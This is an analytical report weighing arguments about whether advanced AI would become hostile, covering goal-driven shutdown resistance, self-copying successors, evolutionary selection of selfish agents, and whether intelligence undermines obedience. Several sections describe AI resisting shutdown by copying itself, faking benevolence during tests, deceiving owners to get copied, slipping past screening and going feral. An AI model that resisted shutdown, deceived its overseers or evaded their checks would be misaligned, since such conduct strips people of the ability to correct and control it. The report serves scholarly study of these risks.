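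But an agent may sometimes have reason to change its goals. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals with it. A machine that depends on people could accept goals that suit them for the same reason.

### Pinker: dominance and misunderstanding

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of subjugation confuses intelligence with motivation, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that humans have desires to dominate rivals and amass resources along with their intelligence because that intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process. A machine that people design need not have those desires.

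This is a good objection to robots like Čapek's Radius, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker's remark about being smart is also close to the orthogonality thesis, so he and Bostrom largely agree on the first premise. Turner and colleagues list Pinker among those who suspect that people are projecting human traits onto machines. They answer that in their model the tendency comes from the layout of the environment, so a robot doesn't need primate ancestors to have it.

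Pinker separately objects to scenarios in which a machine causes disaster by taking an order literally. He calls them self-refuting because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to see that its owners didn't want that. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives the usual answer. A machine acts on the mechanisms its designers built, not on what they hoped it would do. It could understand those hopes perfectly well and still do something else, as a tax lawyer can understand what Parliament intended and still use a loophole. Pinker's own distinction supports this reply. If being smart is different from wanting something, then a machine can know what people want without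 wanting to provide it.

But Pinker's objection has become stronger since designers stopped writing goals by hand. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was no longer among the best, Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and plans to give everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused the plan on the ground that the aim was to save lives. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they seem to pick up what an order leaves unsaid. The exchange is only weak evidence about conduct, since a system can give the right answer about an imaginary case and act differently when it has real tools and a task to finish. But the exchange does count against the idea that a capable machine must take its orders literally.

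Simple systems have learned the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that systems with wider training are less prone to such errors, and that no known case has come close to the scale of a catastrophe. His opponents can reply that a machine with a seriously harmful goal would have a reason to hide it, which makes the lack of known cases less reassuring.

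Pinker adds that engineers test their machines, and that an AI system without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", unable to make its own processors or robots. MIRI replies that a machine could fake benevolence during testing until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Pinker is right that AI would need human help in the factories of 2026, but this dependence protects people only as long as closure stays low.

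### Loosemore: incoherence

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises the same kind of scenario on logical grounds. In his example, a machine that has to maximise human happiness decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The programmers object that its reasoning is known to go wrong, and that this plan is a perfect example. Loosemore argues that the scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. But any intelligent machine, he says, would know that its information is incomplete and its reasoning fallible, so it would contain a contradiction if it treated one of its conclusions as beyond question. He expects such a machine to notice this and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human minds do.

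Loosemore quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, that there is no "ghost in the machine" to read the code and correct the programmer's mistakes. Designers could add a check that makes the machine seek their approval, but the machine might get it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks of this example why a machine that has to consult people first would rewire them before consulting them.

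However, Loosemore's larger argument conflates two kinds of error. A machine can be wrong about the facts, such as whether dopamine will raise its measure of happiness, and an intelligent machine would take its programmers' advice on that seriously. Its goal can also differ from the one its programmers meant to give it, which is an error only by the programmers' standards. People who learn that they like sugar because it once led their ancestors to ripe fruit don't stop liking sugar. Similarly, a machine can decline to change its goal and still be entirely consistent, so the charge of incoherence fails. Loosemore may still be right that machines that weigh many loose considerations are safer than machines with one rigid goal.

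Russell's remedy is to build in the doubt that Loosemore expects machines to develop on their own. The machine's purpose would be to satisfy human values, but it would start out unsure what those values are. Human protests would then be evidence about its actual goal, and it would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Later work on obedience expresses this idea as a mathematical model.

### When the machine is the builder

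The argument is stronger for robots that can build other robots. Copies are useful for most goals, since two chess robots can play more chess than one. Copies also make an off switch less effective. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on designing agents that allow people to turn them off, gives the example of a digital agent that resists shutdown by copying itself to new servers. Bostrom observes that an agent with exact duplicates has less reason to protect any particular body. Such an agent might let people switch off one machine because its copies would still pursue the goal.

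Self-copying also makes resources easier to acquire. Bostrom points out that a single launch of one successful self-copying spacecraft could in time settle much of the reachable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material for defences. When acquiring resources takes so little effort, an agent has reason to do it even if they would help its goal only slightly.

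A machine has a reason to keep its goal, and likewise to give that goal to any successor it builds. It could also build the successor without the restrictions that designers imposed on the first machine. MIRI warns that a machine forbidden to delete a constraint from its code might create new machines without that constraint.

But the builder then faces the same problem that people face now, because its successor is more capable than it is and may not end up with the intended goal. If the builder still has to train the successor instead of writing out its behaviour, it can't just copy its goal across. And if the argument from goals is sound, a successor with a different goal has a reason to disable its builder and take its resources. A builder clever enough to follow the argument could conclude that it should not build the successor.

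Suppose a builder expects to achieve *a* without a successor, a successor with the right goal would achieve *b*, and one with the wrong goal would achieve nothing the builder values. Building a successor is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting the goal right is greater than *a*/*b*. That threshold is 10% for a successor ten times as effective as the builder and 1% for one a hundred times as effective, so a large enough gain can justify building a successor that will probably have the wrong goal. A builder with a modest goal has less to gain. If it is already 99% sure of making its 32 paperclips, it needs to be more than 99% sure that its successor will have the right goal.

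The threat of shutdown weakens this restraint. If people are about to replace the builder, and it expects to achieve only a tenth of what it otherwise would, the 10% threshold falls to 1%. Competition has a similar effect, because a builder that waits may lose to someone else's machine.

Bostrom gives some support to the idea of restraint, suggesting that an all-powerful agent unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that threaten it, as a world government might avoid tools that make rebellion easier. Gallow's result also supports restraint. He thinks self-improvement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't know what she will choose once she is cleverer. The same should hold for a cleverer successor. But restraint need not make a machine friendly, because a machine that fears a rival with different goals also has a reason to stop people from building one.

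If the builder were certain that its successor shared its goal, it would have little reason to hold back and might even step aside. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which the weaker of two AI systems with the same goal destroys itself to let the stronger one take over.

A machine can be much more certain that an exact copy will share its goals than that a more capable successor will, so a cautious machine might copy itself freely but refuse to build anything better. Whether the copies cooperate depends on how their goal is worded. If each aims to have as much chess played as possible, they can cooperate, but if each aims to play as much chess as possible itself, they will compete for chances to play. And if copying introduces errors, selection among the copies could change their goals over many generations, whatever the first machine intended.

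## Arguments from evolution: whether copying would favour selfish machines

Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, without hatred or a plan. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains that a lioness is more willing to mate when she has no young cubs, so a male that kills another male's cubs has more of his own, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Some people expect selection, in which variants that leave more copies become more common, to make machines hostile in a similar way. Their argument doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, because a machine can have traits that help it spread without reasoning about its own survival.

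In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection, which Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*. In plainer words, they are:

- **Variation:** the individuals in a population differ in their form, workings or behaviour.
- **Different rates of copying:** some kinds survive and reproduce more than others in a given environment.
- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents in how successfully they reproduce.

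The conditions are not limited to genes or living things, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers. Browsers differed, people installed some more than others, and each version built on the one before. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft based its replacement, Edge, on the technology behind the rival browser Chrome.

### Which machines meet the conditions

No two robots that leave UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou are exactly alike, but a robot with an unusually smooth gear can't pass it on, since it has no offspring. Robot designs do evolve in a loose sense, because engineers revise the models that sell and drop the others, but people do all the copying. A self-copying factory on von Neumann's plan would come closer to a living population. Its offspring would inherit changes to the tape that holds its building instructions, but not wear to its parts.

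Software easily meets two of the conditions. People run some AI systems on thousands of computers and abandon others, and a copied file is normally identical to the original. But exact copying removes variation. If a million copies have the same instructions and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds), no copy has an advantage to pass on. Random copying errors are unlikely to add much variation. Even in living cells, where evolution relies on these errors, Boudry and Friederich put the rate at no more than about one per ten billion letters of DNA per generation. They class most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection, because the viruses copy themselves but don't vary.

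Variation in AI systems would mostly come from deliberate changes. Developers retrain a model or train it further for a narrower job, and users give it different instructions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also list stored memories, tools, program code and adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) as sources of variation. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during one unbroken run. Two copies with identical weights can therefore come to behave quite differently.

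Selection also requires such a change to be passed to the next generation. An instruction that a user types once and then deletes is not passed on, but a note that every later copy reads is, even if the weights never change. Copies left notes of this kind in one of Anthropic's tests. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as inheriting something, because its developers reuse earlier designs, data and training environments.

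Boudry and Friederich think selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another and redesign systems in large steps, because lines of descent become tangled. But borrowing can also spread a trait faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutation.

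AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions to some degree, but so do domestic dogs such as cocker spaniels. Predicting what kind of machine will spread also requires knowing why some variants spread faster than others.

### Hendrycks: from competition to selfishness

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects competition between organisations to do most of the selecting. His argument goes like this:

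1. Firms and armed forces compete. AI agents are cheaper and faster than people, so organisations that refuse to use them fall behind.
2. After months without a serious mistake, owners stop checking the agents' work. They replace detailed orders with open-ended ones, and give the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
3. Owners set different limits. One tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it tends to get better results.
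4. Organisations use more of the agents that get results, and rivals imitate them. Traits that helped those agents succeed spread too, including skill at deceiving people, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown.
5. Agents start to design other agents. Generations become much shorter, and what the original designers intended matters less and less.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some careful developers build unselfish ones. By selfish he means behaving in ways that spread one's own information, often to the detriment of others. A machine can do this without intending to, so the resulting hostility could be what this report calls indifference.

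The part about shutdown is the most convincing, because it doesn't require the machine to want to survive. Hendrycks imagines two agents, one easy to switch off and the other so built into a firm's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. After a few years, the firm is more likely to be running the second. Many organisations keep an old payroll program for the same reason.

He also considers why evolution sometimes produces cooperation. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. He doubts that either would protect people from machines that surpass them at everything. An AI system's nearest relatives would be its own copies, so kinship might lead machines to cooperate with one another against people. Returning favours would protect people only while they have something to offer. This is Butler's argument from dependence again, which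 weakens as closure rises.

But his definition of selfishness is very broad. He says an AI system that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. A translation program that replaces a translator fits this description, although it does exactly what its buyer wants. If usefulness to a buyer can count as selfishness, it is easy to show that selection favours selfish machines. The claim that selection favours machines that deceive or resist their owners needs further support.

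Hendrycks finds some of that support in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed much better, but even their makers could not fully explain them. Developers did give up a safety property to gain performance, although this doesn't show that the newer systems were more selfish.

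### How quickly a variant takes over

Suppose that 1% of a population of AI agents belongs to a variant that grows 10% each cycle, while the rest grow 5%. A cycle is however long it takes to make a new round of copies. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each cycle. To reach half the population, the variant needs

ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 cycles.

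The change is easy to overlook for most of that time, since the variant still makes up only about 9% of the population after 50 cycles. The other agents do not have to die out, and they are about 125 times as numerous as at the start when their share has fallen to half. The whole process takes a little over eight years if a cycle lasts one month, and about four days if it lasts one hour.

Now suppose inspectors remove some of the faster variant after each round of copying. To cancel its advantage, they must remove a share *s* such that 1.10 × (1 − *s*) = 1.05, or about 4.5%. If they also remove 1% of the harmless agents by mistake, they must remove about 5.5% of the variant instead. In both cases, inspectors can miss most of the variant in each round and still keep its share of the population from growing.

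That is good news for anyone who hopes to control selection, but it assumes that inspectors can tell the variant from the rest and can reach it. If they could reach only 4% of its copies, even perfect detection would not be enough. So the dispute over Hendrycks's argument is largely about whether screening can find selfish machines and whether people will keep control of copying.

### Selection with foresight

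The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a minimal sense, which includes dog breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but his prediction of selfish machines depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks points out in an appendix that biologists consider the distinction of little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions can hold under either kind of selection, but they think the kind of selection determines which traits spread.

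In domestication, people choose which variants to copy based on the traits they want. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and try to weed out any that seem deceitful or domineering. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

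They stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Such a weapon would be fully domesticated in their sense, and the army's enemies would have good reason to fear it. As with Čapek's soldier Robots, the danger depends largely on whom the owner wants to harm.

They also deny that competition between firms must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

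These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety. But airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety because their own lives are at risk, whereas the buyer of an AI agent may lose nothing when it cheats a stranger. Boudry and Friederich say that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. They still see no reason why this would favour selfish machines in particular, and they note that breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing about genes.

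### What buyers reward and what inspectors see

Boudry and Friederich's reply works as long as the traits people select for are unrelated to selfish ones, or opposed to them. They say the pursuit of profit meets this condition, but it doesn't always. Suppose a firm tries out a hundred sales agents and copies the ten that report the highest sales. If lying to customers raises sales, liars will be over-represented among the ten, though nobody at the firm asked for lies. An agent that deceives the firm by exaggerating its own sales figures also has a good chance of being copied. This is domestication, since people control all the copying, but it still favours deceit.

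Inspectors could look for lies directly, but a variant might pass by appearing docile. Boudry and Friederich accept that an intelligent, selfish machine could hide its aims from the people selecting it, but reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selfishness to arise by Darwinian selection, they say, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, with designers never effectively selecting against the trait, and nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that.

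They are right about machines that scheme, but a variant can seem docile without scheming. Rice farmers used to pull up barnyard grass wherever they recognised it. The plants that looked most like rice survived, and one form of the weed now closely resembles young rice. An AI variant that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere could survive screening in the same way.

In the example, suppose screening removes 4.5% of the faster variant each cycle, which keeps its share constant. Now a version appears that grows just as fast and differs only in looking harmless, so inspectors remove only 1% of it each cycle. If it starts as one agent in 10,000, it will make up half the population in about 250 cycles.

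How worrying this is depends on how many cycles pass before inspectors improve their tests. 250 cycles is a very long time if developers replace a model a few times a year and study each one closely, but much shorter for agents that rewrite their own instructions every hour.

### The 2026 paper on evolvable AI

On 20 April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the paper's breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction, while in its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment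 without such control.

Boudry answers the paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and quotes it at length. He treats the two scenarios as equivalent to what he and Friederich call domestication and blind selection. Quillette published a magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in 2026, and Boudry condensed his arguments into a commentary for the Proceedings.

For the ecosystem scenario, the paper cites Tierra, a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, with nobody choosing among them, parasites appear, followed by parasites on the parasites. This is better evidence than an analogy with lions because it shows that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour even in very simple software. But the programs run in a closed environment that people built.

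One argument is that some methods of AI development are moving closer to this scenario. The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a new version, tests the result and repeats the process. The new versions can also be better at writing further versions. Boudry replies that success depends largely on two sets of programming tasks that people chose, so people still decide which agents produce new versions. This is still a breeder scenario, though people no longer review each step.

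#### Whether breeding for intelligence weakens control

The authors also think animal breeding is a poor reason to expect people to keep control of AI. They argue that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people stay in control because they have more of it.

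This isn't quite right about dogs, since breeders selected many of them for obedience, which bears directly on control. Boudry's own counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example shows that one kind of ability can grow without weakening control, but because these programs can only play chess, it doesn't establish the same for general ability.

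Greater intelligence may not be necessary for harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. The announcement adds that AI systems could evolve much faster than animals because they could pass on traits they acquire during use and improve themselves by design.

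#### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich seem to assume that somebody is in charge of domestication. But according to the 2026 paper, anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select its model for docility, but platforms that later use the model may select its descendants for holding users' attention or evading filters, and adversaries may select them for skill at attack.

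Boudry answers that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, bred the crops of the Middle Ages, and that variety of preferences makes it less likely that every lineage will become selfish. He attributes the harm from platforms and adversaries to human intentions, as when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

He is right about who would be to blame. But variety among breeders protects people less if lineages can spread by themselves, because a harmful one would need to arise only once. Variety also makes screening harder, since a company that finds a fault in its model can withdraw its own copies but not everyone else's.

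#### Whether AI deception is the work of selection

The authors say that AI systems already deceive skilfully under ordinary safety precautions, which makes it harder to tell which are safe. Boudry thinks this deception is mostly storytelling, because language models learn from human writing and so produce deceitful text in situations where a person might deceive. In his view, developers respond by retraining the model, so deception makes a system less likely to have descendants.

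In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that deception gives a system leverage over people, whatever the source of the deception, and that this leverage could help the system gain the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that a moth with false eyes on its wings deceives in the biological sense because its genes spread if the trick works. He says that nothing about a language model's future copies depends on whether it fools anyone once it is in use.

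This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point. If developers retrain the models they catch deceiving people, what happens to a model's traits depends on whether it gets caught. Training can also reward deception. Hendrycks notes that people reward a model for what they believe to be true, so an answer that agrees with their mistaken beliefs can score better than a correct one. The feedback Boudry finds missing could therefore exist, and whether it discourages or rewards deception depends on what developers notice. None of this shows that current models have selfish goals.

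Müller and colleagues also object that people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry replies that breeders had to judge dogs the same way until recently. But a dangerous dog can harm only the people near it. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures.

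### When people lose control of copying

A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would do the same if they copied themselves without supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing time or money, blind selection could begin. They agree with Hendrycks that this could gravely endanger human societies, because such systems might strive for dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

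Escape would not make a docile system selfish overnight. A reader commenting on Boudry's first essay observes that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. Boudry makes a related point by contrasting AI systems, which have been domesticated throughout their history, with the Covid virus, whose lineage had evolved in wild animals over an immense period. The delay would give people some time to act, but how much depends on the length of a generation, which can be very short for software.

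Removing escaped systems could leave survivors that are harder to remove. The 2026 paper compares this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison and doubts that anyone could eliminate feral AI completely. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. Most computer viruses don't evolve, however, so the fact that they haven't caused a catastrophe in decades is less reassuring than it seems.

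Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite usually needs its host, much as an AI system in 2026 needs people to supply its chips and electricity. A population of machines with full closure would not need people for this. Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction, but he expects docile AI systems to obstruct feral ones.

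Selection would not necessarily become blind if humans lost control. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent machines would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. The outcome would then depend on what those machines were trying to achieve, so the arguments from goals would matter more than those from evolution.

The two sides largely agree about uncontrolled copying. Both see breeding as fundamentally different from blind selection, and both think it would be dangerous to let AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete without human control. Boudry endorses the 2026 paper's proposal to ban the release of self-copying agents. The two sides disagree about how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, though they grant that evolution did not produce this ability. They want regulation now because they think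 people should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

They also seem to want different degrees of control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the 2026 paper calls for central and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry sees safety in having many separate breeders. Rana and Singh propose a more practical test, which is to ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would make developers of high-impact agents record the ancestry of instructions, memories and added weights, and would forbid agents to acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. A developer could follow these rules for systems it runs on its own computers, but could not enforce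 them on strangers who have downloaded its weights.

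## Arguments that a more intelligent servant is a less useful one

Even a machine that nobody ever copies could be hard to keep as a servant, and Wiener thought intelligence would make it harder. His 1960 article in Science compares the problem to slavery. He says that slavery is bad because it is cruel, and that wanting a slave to be both clever and obedient is also self-contradictory, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposes that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. He expects machines to come closer to the dominance Butler foresaw as they improve.

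Wiener rules out only the combination of complete intelligence and complete obedience, so a servant could still be very intelligent and obey nearly every order. Disobedience also need not make a servant less useful, since the Roman may have grown rich by following his philosopher's advice. The philosopher was also human and had plans of his own, which a machine may not have.

The slogan also runs together at least five different mechanisms:

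- The machine has grounds to trust its own judgement over its principal's.
- The principal cannot follow what the machine is doing in time to correct it.
- The principal states an order badly, and a more capable machine carries it out with greater effect.
- An abler machine knows better when disobedience would pay.
- An advanced mind might have a moral standing that makes it wrong to use it as a tool.

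### Trusting its own judgement

A machine that judges better than the person it serves, and can tell that it does, has grounds to think an order mistaken whenever they disagree. But intelligence alone doesn't make it disobey. A chess program can calculate that its owner's next move will lose the queen and still let him play it. To disobey, a machine must also give the result more weight than the order, and whether it does depends on how people designed and trained it.

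Whether the principal loses by such disobedience depends on the machine's goal. A machine that shares his goal and knows more than he does could serve him better by ignoring his mistaken orders. But the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that a superintelligent adviser would by definition have values different from ours, because one that shared them would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A patient and his doctor both want him to recover, and she is useful because she knows which drug will help.

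The enslaved Greek philosopher could also have run the household while obeying every order, if his master had got used to asking him what to order. The master would then no longer be deciding what the household did, and he might not be able to choose differently if he ever wanted to.

### Speed

Wiener also thinks people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. By the time a driver reacts, he says, the car may already have hit the wall. He compares the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. An overseer who has a working off switch but no timely information has much the same problem.

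Suppose a machine takes one action a second, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and reach the switch. The machine takes 30 more actions in that time, or 3,000 if it works a hundred times faster. This problem comes from the machine's speed, regardless of its intelligence. In another of Wiener's examples, the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" nearly drowns the boy by fetching water, yet shows no sign of intelligence. An owner can deal with the problem by slowing the machine down or making it wait for approval, but he gets less work out of it.

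Greater intelligence can still make the problem worse by giving the supervisor more to understand. Wiener describes checkers programs that analyzed past games and changed how they evaluated positions. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion from a theorem by the cybernetics researchers Conant and Ashby. Under the theorem, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He reasons that people can't control a superintelligent machine because they can't model it. But the theorem describes an ideal regulator, and an owner may need much less. A shepherd can call his dog off the sheep without a model of its brain, as long as the dog reliably responds to the whistle.

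### Badly stated orders

Wiener retells *The Monkey's Paw*, a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener feared a similar outcome from machines that learned to fight a "push-button war" by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

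Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the more computing power a machine has for planning, the more it can amplify a small ambiguity in its instructions. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a gap in an order and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A machine that looks at ten plans and takes the best has about a 1% chance of choosing one that exploits the gap. The chance rises to 63% if it looks at a thousand plans, and to near certainty if it looks at ten thousand.

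But intelligence should also help a machine work out what an order means, as Pinker argued. More intelligence therefore has two opposite effects on usefulness, and which is larger depends on whether the machine acts on what it has understood.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" He distinguishes four kinds of control:

- **Explicit:** the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
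- **Implicit:** the car pulls over at the first safe place.
- **Aligned:** the car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated:** the car doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Most passengers would prefer the car that pulls over safely to the one that stops on the highway, even though it takes the order less literally. Few would want the car that drives them to the gym. That car need not be more intelligent than the one that finds a rest stop, but it acts on its own view of what is good for the passenger.

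Yampolskiy concludes that people's control over AI falls as its capability and autonomy rise. He illustrates this with a graph, but the curves are a sketch, not measurements. He also offers a proof that explicit control can never be complete, because a machine ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys whatever it does. But the same would be true of a less intelligent machine that understood the order, so the proof doesn't show that intelligence reduces control. Owners also have no need to give such an order. Yampolskiy accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with limited risk.

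### Knowing when disobedience pays

Political economists have studied a similar problem in dictatorships. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin try to explain why dictators often choose mediocre ministers. The political scientist Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls their model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In it, an outside enemy threatens the ruler, and his minister, or vizier, can betray him. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy would win, so he knows better when to change sides. A weak ruler may therefore be safer with a less competent vizier.

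In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of all challengers are strong enough to win with the vizier's help, and the other half would fail even with it. If the vizier betrays the ruler, he gains 10 if the challenger wins and loses 20 if the challenger fails. If he stays loyal, he gets 0 either way. A vizier who can't tell strong challengers from weak ones expects to lose 5 on average by betraying the ruler, so he always stays loyal.

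Now suppose the vizier judges challengers correctly with probability *p*. When he thinks a challenger is strong, betrayal is worth

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

to him, which is positive if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A vizier who is right 90% of the time will side with half of all challengers, although he is no greedier than the dull one. The ruler could keep him loyal by paying him more than 7, the value of betrayal at that level of skill. He then has to decide whether a competent vizier is worth the extra cost.

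Better judgement can also make a vizier more loyal. If a successful betrayal were worth 30, a vizier who couldn't tell strong challengers from weak ones would betray the ruler every time, because betrayal would earn the vizier 5 on average. A vizier with perfect judgement would betray the ruler only when the challenger was strong, which is half the time. The ruler would be no safer, though, since the strong challengers would win in both cases.

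The analogy works only if the machine has aims of its own that disobedience would serve. A vizier who would gain nothing from a successful betrayal can only lose by attempting one, so he will stay loyal however good his judgement is. Intelligence alone is therefore not enough for this mechanism to operate. But the aims can be modest, since Russell's coffee robot could gain from disobedience just by wanting to fetch the coffee.

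Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja have developed a model in which the agent can seize power. According to their abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents earn more for the ruler but are also more of a threat. They have more reason to attempt a coup because, once in power, they would be better at preventing the next one. Rulers who use agents at all therefore choose moderately competent ones.

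Gehlbach's example is Stalin's right-hand man Molotov, who was more capable than Trotsky claimed but no match for Trotsky himself. Rulers too inept to be confident of winning a contest for power may do without a right-hand man, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Very competent rulers can risk having very competent agents. For most of his time in power, Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey.

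If machines with their own aims behaved like these agents, greater intelligence would make them more useful up to a point and less useful after that. That point would depend on the supervisor. A company that tested and monitored its machines well could safely use more intelligent ones than a careless company could.

This is a theoretical suggestion, which the historical cases illustrate but don't test. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the original paper calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work. Another important difference is that a dictator has to choose among people who already have ambitions, while a machine's designers have at least some influence over what it aims at.

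### Moral standing

Wiener mentions the cruelty of slavery but sets it aside, though it raises a separate problem. If a machine could suffer, or had interests that mattered morally, it might be wrong to use it as a tool even if it obeyed every order. Its owner might owe it rest or freedom. Such duties would limit how people may use the machine without reducing what it is able to do for them.

Intelligence and the capacity to suffer don't have to go together. A mouse can suffer but can't plan a journey across Europe. Route-planning software can plan one, yet hardly anyone thinks that people wrong the software by using it. Intelligence matters more in theories that base moral standing on the ability to reason rather than to feel, but even under those theories, skill at one kind of task would probably not be enough to qualify.

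### Disobedience as a service

A servant can be more useful if it sometimes disobeys. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of guide dogs, which trainers teach to refuse an order to step forward when a car is coming.

Mirsky thinks robots should be able to refuse orders in a similar way, and describes a procedure with five steps:

1. The robot has a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe.
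2. It interprets what the handler wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the handler plans to achieve this.
4. It checks whether the plan fits both the handler's immediate aim and the standing goal.
5. If there is a conflict, it suggests another plan, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

More intelligence would help with most of these steps. A guide robot might see that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't safely manage. It could then suggest a different route before they take the wrong one. That is more useful than stopping at the kerb, and the handler still decides which way to go.

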